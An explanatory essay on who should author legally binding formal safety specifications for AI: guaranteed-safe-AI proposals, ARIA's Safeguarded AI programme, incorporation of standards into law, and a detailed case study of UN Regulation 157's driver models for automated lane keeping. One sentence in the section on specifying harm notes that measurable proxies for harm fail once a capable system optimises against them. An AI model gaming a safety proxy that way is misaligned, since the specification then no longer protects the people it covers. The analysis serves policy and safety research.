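# Who writes legally binding formal safety specifications for AI systems

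## What a binding formal specification is and who could write it

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers write these specifications in logic, mathematics or program code, and have long used them for chip designs and aircraft controllers. Some AI researchers want to extend the practice to advanced AI, so that a developer could deploy a powerful system only with a proof that it meets a formal safety specification. The proposal is called guaranteed safe AI, and much of the debate is about whether anyone can produce the proofs.

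If a legislature takes up the proposal, somebody has to write the specification that a system is proved to meet. Once the law makes that specification binding, its definitions and numbers determine what counts as safe, including for people who have never heard of it. The four plausible authors are a regulator; a standards body (an organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical standards by consensus); the developer, whose own document an authority then approves; and the public, through comments on a draft.

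### An invented example: the infusion pump

An infusion pump is the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein. The rule and all the numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose the law allows the pump to deliver at most X millilitres in any T minutes. If V(t) is the total volume delivered by minute t, the rule is

V(t + T) − V(t) ≤ X, for every t ≥ 0.

X and T are parameters, numbers that set how strict the specification is.

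The pump's software controls volume only by turning a motor, so a proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings against which to check the system. In this example, the model is that each motor step pushes out between 0.009 and 0.011 ml. The last component is the verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. With X = 10 and T = 60, the verifier must show that the software never orders more than 909 steps in any hour, since 909 × 0.011 = 9.999 and one more step might break the limit.

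A formula can limit a pump to X ml in any 60 minutes, but logic can't determine that X should be 10. The length of the window also matters. A limit of 1 ml in any 6 minutes allows the same average rate as 10 ml in any 60 minutes, but it is stricter. An hour splits into ten six-minute stretches, so a pump that keeps the six-minute limit also keeps the hourly one. A pump that keeps only the hourly limit could deliver all 10 ml in a single minute, which may not matter much for salt water but could kill a patient receiving an opioid.

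A single X also can't suit every patient. A limit low enough for a newborn leaves an adult in pain, so drafters who set one X for everyone are trading newborns' safety against adults' pain relief, even if they don't notice. They could make X depend on body weight, but someone would still have to choose the function.

Two further choices are easier to miss. The first is a lower limit on delivery, which patients need because a pump that never delivers any drug satisfies the formula. The second is the world model, which can be wrong. If a kinked tube lets pressure build up and then releases the stored drug in a burst, the figure of 0.011 ml is false, and the proof, though still mathematically valid, does not apply to the real pump. If an authority writes the specification but leaves the world model to the manufacturer, the manufacturer decides part of the rule.

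### What the proposals assume about the author

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest statement of the approach. In its Definition 3.1, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system. The verifier must supply a proof, a probability bound or something comparable. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The specification must encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

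The definition contains little else about authorship, and the word "ideally" allows many arrangements. A company that wrote its specification alone could still claim to meet the definition if it could argue that the criteria were society's.

The appendix has a more formal version, which shows where the gap is. Write π for the AI's policy (the rule by which it picks actions), m for the world model and ψ for the specification. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". The mathematics doesn't determine what that set should be. For the pump, ψ could be the probability that a pump gets through a year without breaking the limit, and the permissible set could be everything from 0.999999 upwards. This threshold is a third parameter beside X and T, and probably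 the one most likely to cause political conflict, because it sets how many accidents are allowed. With a million pumps in use, 0.999999 allows about one overdose a year.

The kind of specification determines how much its author has to know. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. They do not assign authors to the levels, so the right-hand column is an inference from the kind of text involved.

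| Level | What serves as the specification | Who would have to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Whoever picks the judges |
| 2 | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | A legal drafter, and in effect the company that trained the interpreter |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Engineers from the field, with somebody entitled to set the numbers |
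| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks supplying some human concepts | Logicians, and the people who choose and label the training examples |
| 5 | Specifications that AI composes from parts humans have audited | Auditors with the time and the power to reject parts |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties | A large standing body drawn from many disciplines |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | No institution that exists |

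At level 2, the working meaning of the natural-language text would sit inside the interpreting model, so the company could alter the rule by retraining the model. This level still looks attractive to a legislature, which already writes in natural language. Level 4 has a less obvious version of the same problem. If a formula forbids a car to hit a pedestrian, and a neural network decides what a pedestrian is, then the people who labelled its training images wrote part of the law when they decided whether wheelchair users and children on scooters count as pedestrians. At level 5, humans mainly edit what AI systems draft. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different results. That would help any human author, but a committee that approves a thousand machine-drafted clauses a week can hardly be called their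 author.

The pump rule belongs at level 3. The model of a careful driver that a UN committee wrote into its regulation on automated lane keeping also belongs roughly at that level. There seems to be little legal experience with anything higher.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) split the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They want AI to do most of the coding and proving, and humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to check that it leaves out nothing desirable.

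Tegmark and Omohundro do not settle whether society, government experts or industry would write the specifications. Their model is drug approval, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts, for instance at the US Food and Drug Administration, before it may sell a drug. They say the standards for AI would be "agreed upon by society", but they also call for "global industry standards" to determine what code powerful hardware may run.

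Tegmark and Omohundro's method of enforcement makes the choice more important. The law would require hardware makers to build machines that refuse to run any code without a proof of compliance, so compliance would no longer depend on fear of the courts. An inspector can overlook violations of an absurd rule, and a judge can read an exception into it, but a chip would enforce a mistaken X as reliably as a correct one. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow amendments through "provable meta-contracts", secure hardware that controls how other such rules are created and changed, for example by fixing a voting procedure, but they leave open who gets a vote.

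### ARIA and the attempt to let the public choose

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has treated the question of who should write safety specifications as a research problem. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, part of a £59 million programme of the same name, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from law, economics and the social and political sciences. ARIA asked how representative groups could deliberate over safety specifications and acceptable risk, and which bargaining methods could handle differences that deliberation cannot resolve.

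It also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, which nuclear and aviation regulators use to set tolerable risk. These curves plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. A simple limit is F ≤ C/Nᵃ, where C sets the overall level of risk and a expresses how much worse people find one large disaster than many small accidents with the same total death toll. If a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and if a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Engineers can measure whether a reactor stays under the curve, but they can't determine a by measuring the reactor.

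ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists teams for six projects. One, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, concerns specifications produced by public deliberation. Another, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, deals with aggregating people's safety preferences. Brill also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), the most exact proposal so far for turning many opinions into a list of acceptable options. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they could accept. An option may then be excluded if too few people accept it, if it falls disproportionately hard on a minority, or if a clearly better one is available.

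Under what Dong and colleagues call the disapproval veto core, a minority can block an option that most people accept. A group of s people out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the options to it. Suppose ten people consider five values of X for the pump: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 ml an hour. Seven would accept any of them. The other three, who have small children on the ward, prefer lower values and find 10 unacceptable. A rule that admits any value half the voters accept would admit 10. Under the veto core, the three parents can block it because they prefer four of the five values to it, a share of 0.8, which exceeds the 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 required for a group of three. They cannot block 8, because they prefer only three of the five values to it. Two parents could not block even 10, because they would need a share above 0.8.

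The theory covers continuous ranges as well as short lists, so it could handle X and T together. Someone still has to draw up the options and decide how much support is sufficient. Dong and colleagues say that threshold depends on the application, such as 90% in one setting and perhaps 40% in another. The procedure returns a set of tolerable options, and someone else later picks the one to enact. Their experiments use data from political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions, so the method has not yet been tested on engineering limits.

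*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies voting theory to the AI system itself, modeling it as a voting rule that takes in stakeholders' preferences and selects an outcome. By that standard, many current systems do worse than a dictatorship, where at least one voter's preferences count, because they have no channel for such input. A binding specification would come before that selection, limiting which outcomes the system may choose.

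ARIA's programme has changed direction. It set out in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers", systems that check an AI's outputs against a specification before they take effect. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on that less likely and emphasises making society more resilient. ARIA also moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities without a dedicated team. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, on proofs for real software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

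Collective choice of specifications remains part of the thesis. Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But the demonstrations will now come mostly from cybersecurity, where people disagree far less about the desired property (no intruder gets in) than they do about a death rate. The demonstrations may well show that the proofs scale, though they will probably reveal little about how a public would choose C or a.

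### Whether anyone can specify harm

All of this assumes that the harm people want to prevent can be written as a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the difficult example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on so many facts about that person's life that the world model would have to be enormous. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Measurable proxies for harm tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* adds that a specification which fits the training and testing conditions may still reward unacceptable behaviour in new ones.

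People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, and more computing power would not resolve those disagreements. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve this sort of vagueness, and that it calls for deliberation about the politics of a system's development and the context in which it is used.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formal definition of harm that depends on a judgement about what is normal. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a "default" utility represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if the actual outcome falls below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the pump withholds a painkiller, the patient spends the night in pain (utility 0.6), and the dose would have brought relief (0.9). The pump caused harm if the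 default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The default is a judgement about what patients are owed, and someone has to make it before the definition can be applied. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Proponents reply to the sceptics that they can specify less. One can often state a property of the whole system even when one cannot describe its parts. For example, "the car keeps at least this distance from other objects" is an ordinary formula, though nobody can write down what it is to recognise a cyclist correctly in every image. Dalrymple and colleagues and Tegmark and Omohundro both list modest targets, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Other examples are a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI chip that works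 only within a set area. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim at, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs.

The reply is sound for those targets but weaker for the very capable, general systems that motivate the demand for proofs. The convincing specifications concern logins, distances and lists of pathogens. The main dispute is whether enough of these narrow properties would together protect against a general system, and nobody has settled it.

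Authorship still matters under the narrow approach, because someone has to decide which pathogens go on the list and which harms to leave out of the formulas because they are too hard to write. The second decision may matter more, and the text contains no record of it.

### How a text comes to bind

A specification is binding when the law attaches consequences to failing to meet it. It can become binding in several ways, and who actually writes it depends partly on which one is used.

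The simplest way to make a formal specification binding is to print the formula in the rule itself. If a regulator publishes "no pump shall deliver more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes", it must amend the rule to change the 10. In the United States, that usually requires notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and must answer the significant ones. This is the public's main way to influence the specification, but it makes the public a co-author at most, since the agency writes the draft and decides what to do with the comments.

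Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of the law by naming it instead of reprinting it, as in "pumps must meet Standard P". Static incorporation fixes one edition. If the committee that writes Standard P learns of deaths and lowers a limit from 10 to 8 in its next edition, the legal limit stays at 10 until the regulator acts. Dynamic incorporation adopts each new edition when it takes effect, so a legislature that chooses it gives a private body the power to change the law. The limit of 8 would then bind without any action by the regulator, and so would a limit of 12 if manufacturers on the committee persuaded their colleagues to adopt it.

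The European Union has a softer arrangement. The law states a general requirement, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the result, it becomes a harmonised standard. Products that meet it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take them to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. A manufacturer may depart from the standard but must then show by other means that its product is safe. This is slower and riskier, so most manufacturers have reason to follow the standard. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism for high-risk systems. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications.

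The developer can also write the text and have an authority approve it. Type approval, an authority's decision that a vehicle or component design may be sold, can work this way when the rules require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. One pump maker might defend an X of 12 and another an X of 7, each with its own world model, and the authority could accept both. The numbers are binding because the approval depends on them, even though legislators never voted on them.

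The way a specification becomes legally binding does not always show who wrote it. A regulator can copy a committee's formula into its own rule, and the committee may have taken that formula from a company.

### Four tests for an author

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to set the number X. The people who bear the risk should have some control over whoever sets it, by electing them, by taking part in the decision, or at least by being able to challenge the number in court. A regulator that answers to a parliament starts with a much stronger claim to legitimacy than a private committee, but this advantage shrinks if the regulator adopts the committee's numbers without examining them.

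A technically competent author needs to understand the system as well as formal logic. Such an author notices that a pump that delivers nothing passes the test, knows that kinked tubes release bursts, and can tell whether a manufacturer's world model omits those bursts. Developers usually know the most about their own systems, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient number, so an author's knowledge and interests need separate scrutiny.

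Speed of updating is how quickly a corrected number takes legal effect after someone discovers that the old one is wrong. For AI, that discovery may come within weeks of deployment. But faster updating is not always better, because each change to a specification can invalidate existing proofs, and a rule that changes every month gives developers no stable target and commenters no time to read it.

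Public access means that anyone can get the binding text for free and use it. An outsider who wants to find the flaw in the pump rule needs a copy of the formal specification that a computer can process, not just one to read, together with the world model and the reasons for the parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues count easier democratic oversight among the main benefits of their approach, because outside observers and regulators can audit and discuss a concrete specification. The affected public can't audit or discuss the text if it is behind a standards body's paywall or in a manufacturer's confidential file.

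## Automated lane keeping: a UN committee writes a driver model into law

An automated lane keeping system drives a car along a motorway lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else. UN Regulation 157 sets the requirements such a system must meet for type approval, and several of them are formulas. The regulation resembles the invented pump rule more than most safety law does, because a public body chose the numbers and wrote them into a binding rule.

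That body is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where government delegates meet under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply one of its regulations recognise each other's approvals. Working groups draft the text, and the delegates vote on it. Governments and associations of carmakers and parts suppliers submit papers to the working groups.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) and its amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), share a central requirement that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Much of the formal material separates preventable crashes from unpreventable ones, using a "competent and careful human driver" as the benchmark. If that driver could have avoided a crash, the automated car has to avoid it too. If not, the car only has to limit the damage, so the law is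 more lenient when the benchmark driver is slower to react.

### The formulas that bind

The simplest formula sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = v × t

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second and t is a time gap that grows with speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Time gap, cars and vans (s) | Distance (m) | Time gap, buses and lorries (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
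| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

The system interpolates between rows, so a car at 35 km/h must keep a gap of 1.35 s, or 13.1 m. The UN committee's table stops at 60 km/h. Above that speed, UNECE leaves the gap to the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving.

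Paragraph 5.2.5 covers a harder case, the cut-in, where a slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the space just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed v_rel. It is measured when the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the intruder keeps a constant speed lower than the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

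The formula comes from braking physics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v_rel²/(2 × 6) to shed the closing speed, and it closes another v_rel × 0.35 metres before the brakes take full effect. Dividing both terms by v_rel gives the right-hand side. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the intruder 40 km/h, the closing speed is 5.56 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.81 s, and the corresponding gap is 4.5 m. If the gap at that moment is longer, the automated car must avoid the crash.

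The conditions attached to the formula amount to a small world model, which does not cover an intruder who cuts in and then brakes. The committee accepted that the system may not always avoid a crash in such cases, and added only that it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The general duty about preventable collisions still applies, and the model drivers become important there.

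The amended version also has a formula for lane changes, with parameters labelled A, B and C. In an ordinary lane change, unless national traffic rules are more specific, the car must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than A = 3.0 m/s². The calculation assumes that the other driver starts braking B = 0.4 s after the manoeuvre begins, or 1.4 s if the automated car did not have that vehicle in full view for one second beforehand. The gap between them must never be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in C = 1.0 s. If the human driver has failed to take over and the car is trying to reach a safe stop, A rises to 3.7 m/s² and C can fall to 0.5 s. These numbers divide risk between the people in the automated car and the people behind it, so choosing them is the same kind of decision as setting one dose limit for newborns and adults.

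*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways a regulator could set safety requirements for these vehicles. It could set an overall target, such as a number of deaths, and leave the developer to prove that the system meets it. It could set a target for a fixed list of traffic scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. It could specify which crashes a system must avoid, as the cut-in rule does. Or it could dictate how the system drives, as the following-distance rule does.

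Mattas and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), designed one of the two driver models now in the regulation. They find the third approach attractive because developers know what to build and authorities can check it fairly easily. Its weakness, they say, is that it doesn't show how many accidents a compliant fleet would have. The committee chose reaction times and braking rates, which will determine the death rate, without ever having to decide what death rate was tolerable.

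The manufacturer uses documents, track tests and road tests, rather than a mathematical proof, to demonstrate compliance. A technical service acting for the approval authority checks this evidence.

### Model 1: a driver who reacts

The two model drivers are in Annex 3 of the amended regulation. The annex's title begins with "Guidance", and its text says "guidance can be taken" from either model on whether a crash was preventable. The duty to avoid preventable crashes is binding, but the models only help to interpret it. A manufacturer could therefore in principle argue from a different model, but it would have to persuade an authority without numbers from the regulation to rely on.

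The drafting is not quite consistent, because the parameters of model 1 "should" apply while those of model 2 "shall" apply. A sensible reading is that nobody has to use model 2, but anyone who does must use its parameters unchanged. The two models often disagree, and Annex 3 has no rule for those cases.

Model 1 reacts to a cut-in as follows:

1. Vehicles wander a little within their lanes, so the model driver ignores the other vehicle until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
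2. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s pass before the brakes come on.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², and stays there. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s.

The driver never steers and never eases off early. If the simulated car hits the intruder, the crash counts as unpreventable.

We can calculate the shortest gap at which the model driver can still avoid a crash, measured when the car cutting in leaves its 0.375 m zone. The two cars are again travelling at 60 and 40 km/h, so the closing speed is still 5.56 m/s.

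- During perception and delay, 1.15 s in all, the gap shrinks by 1.15 × 5.56 = 6.39 m.
- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 2.88 m, and the closing speed falls to 3.28 m/s.
- At full braking, the car needs 3.28² / (2 × 7.59) = 0.71 m to match the intruder's speed.

The total is 9.98 m, so a crash is preventable if the gap is about 10 m or more. The 2 s condition makes no difference here, because any gap under 11.1 m meets it at this closing speed.

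Few people outside the working group would have noticed if the committee had written 0.8 s of perception time instead of 0.4 s, but the gap would have shrunk by a further 2.22 m before braking, raising the limit to 12.2 m. Every cut-in at these speeds with a gap between 10 and 12.2 m would then have been classed as unpreventable instead of preventable.

Even the printed text is open to interpretation, so two competent teams can build different driver models from it, which a specification precise enough for a machine to check should not allow. In the regulation, perception takes 0.4 s however fast the intruder moves sideways. Mattas and colleagues, working from the original version, coded it as the time the intruder takes to move 0.72 m sideways. The two readings agree only when the intruder moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, perception takes 1.44 s under the second reading, and the shortest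 gap at which a crash is preventable in the example grows from 10 m to nearly 16 m.

### Model 2: a driver who anticipates

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no thresholds with degrees between 0 and 1. It represents a good driver, who lifts off the accelerator or brakes gently on seeing trouble develop and so seldom needs to brake hard.

The model first checks whether the two paths will cross. It looks for a slower vehicle ahead that is moving sideways towards the automated car, and then tests whether

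sideways gap / sideways speed < (lengthwise gap + both vehicles' lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time the other vehicle needs to reach the car's path, and the right side is the time the car needs to get completely past it, plus a small margin. Suppose the other vehicle is 35 m ahead and 1.6 m to the side, and both are 5 m long. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 40 km/h, the right side is 8.2 s. A sideways drift of only 0.2 m/s makes the left side 8.0 s, which is short enough to count as a risk.

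The model then computes two indices. The proactive index compares the gap with the distance the car would need if the other vehicle suddenly braked at 7 m/s². With the car at 60 km/h, the other vehicle at 40 km/h and the regulation's reaction time of 0.75 s, the index is 0 when the gap exceeds 42.4 m, because the car could stop comfortably, at 4 m/s² or less. It reaches 1 at 28.8 m, where the car would have to brake at its maximum of 6 m/s². Between those distances, the model brakes in proportion to the index. At 35 m the index is about 0.55, so the model brakes at 0.55 × 4, or roughly 2.2 m/s².

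The critical index covers emergencies and assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed. In the same example, the index starts to rise at 8.0 m and reaches 1 at 6.7 m, and braking increases with it from 4 to 6 m/s².

Once the paths seem likely to cross, model 2 starts to slow down 42 m behind the intruder, but model 1 does not brake until the gap is under about 11 m. Most of the later disagreement about the models comes from this difference.

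Mattas and colleagues list the comfortable braking rate as 3 m/s² in their paper, but the regulation has 4 m/s². The change made the benchmark driver less cautious, because the model starts braking at 42 m instead of 54 m.

### Where the numbers came from

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an online archive's index of the drafting papers, lets outsiders trace roughly who wrote the regulation. It records that in January 2019 Germany was circulating a consolidated draft, while OICA, which represents carmakers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, were proposing wording for the definitions. A year later both groups commented on proposed deceleration thresholds, and two days after that Japan submitted thresholds for the cut-in test.

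The inequality in paragraph 5.2.5 took shape in February 2020. Germany's *ALKS: Motivation of Cut-In Requirements* (2020) gave the reasoning for the proposed requirement, and OICA's *ALKS: Avoidance criteria for cut-in situation* (2020) followed two days later. That week's meeting report lists the formula's terms as an open item and cites the OICA paper beside it. Governments settled the numbers, but carmakers helped define the options. It is hard to tell from outside who first proposed 6 m/s² or 0.35 s.

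Model 1 has a clearer origin. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's expert presented the draft appendix on critical traffic scenarios at the same meeting, and Russia's expert asked how those scenarios related to the main text. The regulation does not explain the parameters. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found some of the background in a framework published by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Mattas and colleagues trace the 0.375 m wandering distance to the same association and say the model's developers observed drivers extensively.

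An association of companies that must pass the test thus published much of the rationale for it. The numbers may still be right. Carmakers have studied braking for decades, and few delegates could have produced such figures alone. But a critic who wants to know why the driver model uses 0.4 s for perception has to look in an industry document.

Model 2 came from the Commission's side and met resistance. The order of events here is taken from the titles in GlobalAutoRegs' 2021 index. In April, OICA and CLEPA filed observations on the Commission's "alternative approach" to assessing performance. In May, the JRC replied in *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021) to OICA's comments on additional scenarios and on grading scenarios by how critical they are. In June, the industry groups submitted a paper on anticipatory behaviour and the higher speed limit, and the JRC presented its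 fuzzy model. In July, the groups filed "concerns" about the proposed performance model and a paper on feasible decelerations. By the autumn, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters were introducing the new model "for reference", and the working party had postponed any decision.

The final text includes both models as guidance, which looks like a compromise. The Commission got its anticipating driver into the regulation, and manufacturers that prefer the older model, whose driver brakes later, can still cite it.

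OICA and CLEPA, together or separately, signed at least 35 of the 169 papers in the archive's 2021 index, and Japan signed at least 25. No named author in the 2020 or 2021 index is a consumer organisation or a group for road-crash victims. Anyone can now read the papers, and many standards committees are less open. Unlike a US agency under notice and comment, however, the committee has no duty to answer comments from the public. Its claim to legitimacy rests on the governments that vote, which are only indirectly accountable to their own electorates for those votes.

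### The comparison with the industry's RSS model

A third model also competed for a place in the amendment. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Intel and its driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, whatever software drives it. Its main formula gives a safe distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

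Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ is the car's reaction time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, b is the deceleration the car can achieve by braking, while B is the deceleration the vehicle ahead might achieve. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance, and the car must act when both distances are too short. With the values Mattas and colleagues chose (ρ = 0.75 s, a = 3 m/s², b = B = 6 m/s²), the safe distance for the 60 and 40 km/h example is about 33 m. RSS is thus anticipatory, much like the fuzzy model, but it applies either full braking or none.

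Mattas and colleagues compared RSS, the fuzzy model, model 1 and the cut-in inequality on the 99 most severe cut-ins in accident-free drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne. Since human drivers had avoided a crash in every one, a sound benchmark should classify all 99 as preventable. RSS and the fuzzy model did, but model 1 classified nine as unpreventable and the inequality classified 14 that way. The human drivers in those cases never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had seen the cut-in coming and slowed early, which neither of the regulation's original tests allowed for.

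The researchers also checked for false alarms, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes. The order reversed, with the fuzzy model braking in 6.5% of the pairs, RSS in 0.3%, and the two original tests almost never. Mattas and colleagues argue that the fuzzy model's braking was mild and resembled the pattern of real drivers, who slowed at some point in most of the recordings for one reason or another. RSS braked less often but much harder, which they expect would surprise drivers behind.

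RSS also failed when an intruder drifted across slowly from a short distance ahead. RSS made the car brake, and the intruder hit it. A car that kept its speed would have passed before the paths met.

Alms, Couéraud and Wagner of the German Aerospace Centre later reran the cut-in simulations with an adapted version of the JRC's code (*Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, 2024). They counted how often each model crashed across a grid of speeds and distances.

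| Test or model | Real cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable, of 99 (Mattas and colleagues) | False alarms, of 243,897 pairs (Mattas and colleagues) | Simulated crashes up to 60 km/h (Alms and colleagues) | Simulated crashes at 70–130 km/h (Alms and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in inequality | 14 | 0 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| RSS | 0 | 786 | 5.3% | 10.4% |
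| Model 2 (fuzzy) | 0 | 15,782 | 5.6% | 11.5% |

The percentages come from a grid of invented cases, so they don't predict crash rates on real roads. The inequality does worse than model 1 on the real cut-ins and better on the grid, so the result depends heavily on the mix of cases. But in both studies, the two original tests excuse far more crashes than the two anticipating models do. Alms and colleagues remark that in some examples even a simple real system could outperform the regulation's requirement, and they could not tell whether the committee had intended this.

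The JRC's result warrants caution because its researchers designed the winning model, chose whatever model parameters they had to supply, and coded RSS themselves for a use that was not its developers' main purpose. They acknowledge that their sample is small, with 99 cases and no accidents. They also interpreted model 1 as using the fixed 0.72 m of sideways movement, which delays its reaction to slow cut-ins and may explain part of its poor score. The choice of model hardly mattered for cut-outs, where the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle. No driver could have anticipated the obstacle, so the reaction time and maximum braking rate determined the result.

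### Replaying real near-crashes

Ordinary motorway traffic is an easy test for a model that is supposed to describe emergencies. Olleja and colleagues used near-crashes instead, taken from SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins in which the driver had to brake suddenly, removed the driver's reaction so that the car continued at constant speed, and then used each of the two UN models to control the car.

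With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. Model 1 crashed in three. It braked in 34 events, in 27 of them later than the human, and its median delay relative to the human across all 34 was half a second. In all three crashes, the intruder was moving sideways quickly. Model 1 always waits for 0.375 m and then 1.15 s, whether the intruder drifts or swerves, while people react faster when the danger is more urgent.

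Model 2 avoided every crash. It braked before the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 s across all 38. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that Model 2 may be too careful.

An over-cautious benchmark can make the law require the impossible. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, settles, and then swerves across two seconds later. Model 2 would have slowed at the first drift and avoided the crash, so the crash would count as preventable, even though a careful human who sensibly ignored the drift might have been unable to avoid it.

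The study cannot support an estimate of how often model 1 would crash on a European motorway. Its events came from a pool of 685, but an earlier student project had resources to review only 209, essentially the first 209 on the list. The students and then the researchers cut those to 38 by removing events with poor video, bends, distracted drivers, very low speeds, little apparent danger or drivers who steered instead of braking. All but three of the 685 were near-crashes, and the 38 contained no crashes, so the human drivers' perfect record is a result of the selection. Three crashes in 24 is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 32%. The roads were American, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35.

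It does support the narrower claim that the "competent and careful" driver is not a reliable minimum standard. If the reconstructions are accurate, ordinary drivers, many of them young, avoided three crashes that this driver did not, and three clear cases are enough. The finding that model 1 tends to brake late is also fairly solid for cut-ins of this type, since it rests on 34 events. The case against model 2 is weaker, because model 2 imitates drivers who brake early and gently, and those drivers were unlikely to enter the dataset.

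### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted it to traffic jams. Germany had already proposed amendments to raise the limit in July 2020, and it presented its case on speed range and lane changes that September. A special group met throughout 2021. The World Forum adopted the new version in June 2022, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records, and it took effect on 4 January 2023. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but the car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

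About two and a half years passed between the first German proposal and legal effect. That is quick for a treaty body whose regulation binds dozens of countries, and the delegates were also settling new rules for lane changes and public-road tests. But a carmaker can change its driving software many times in that period.

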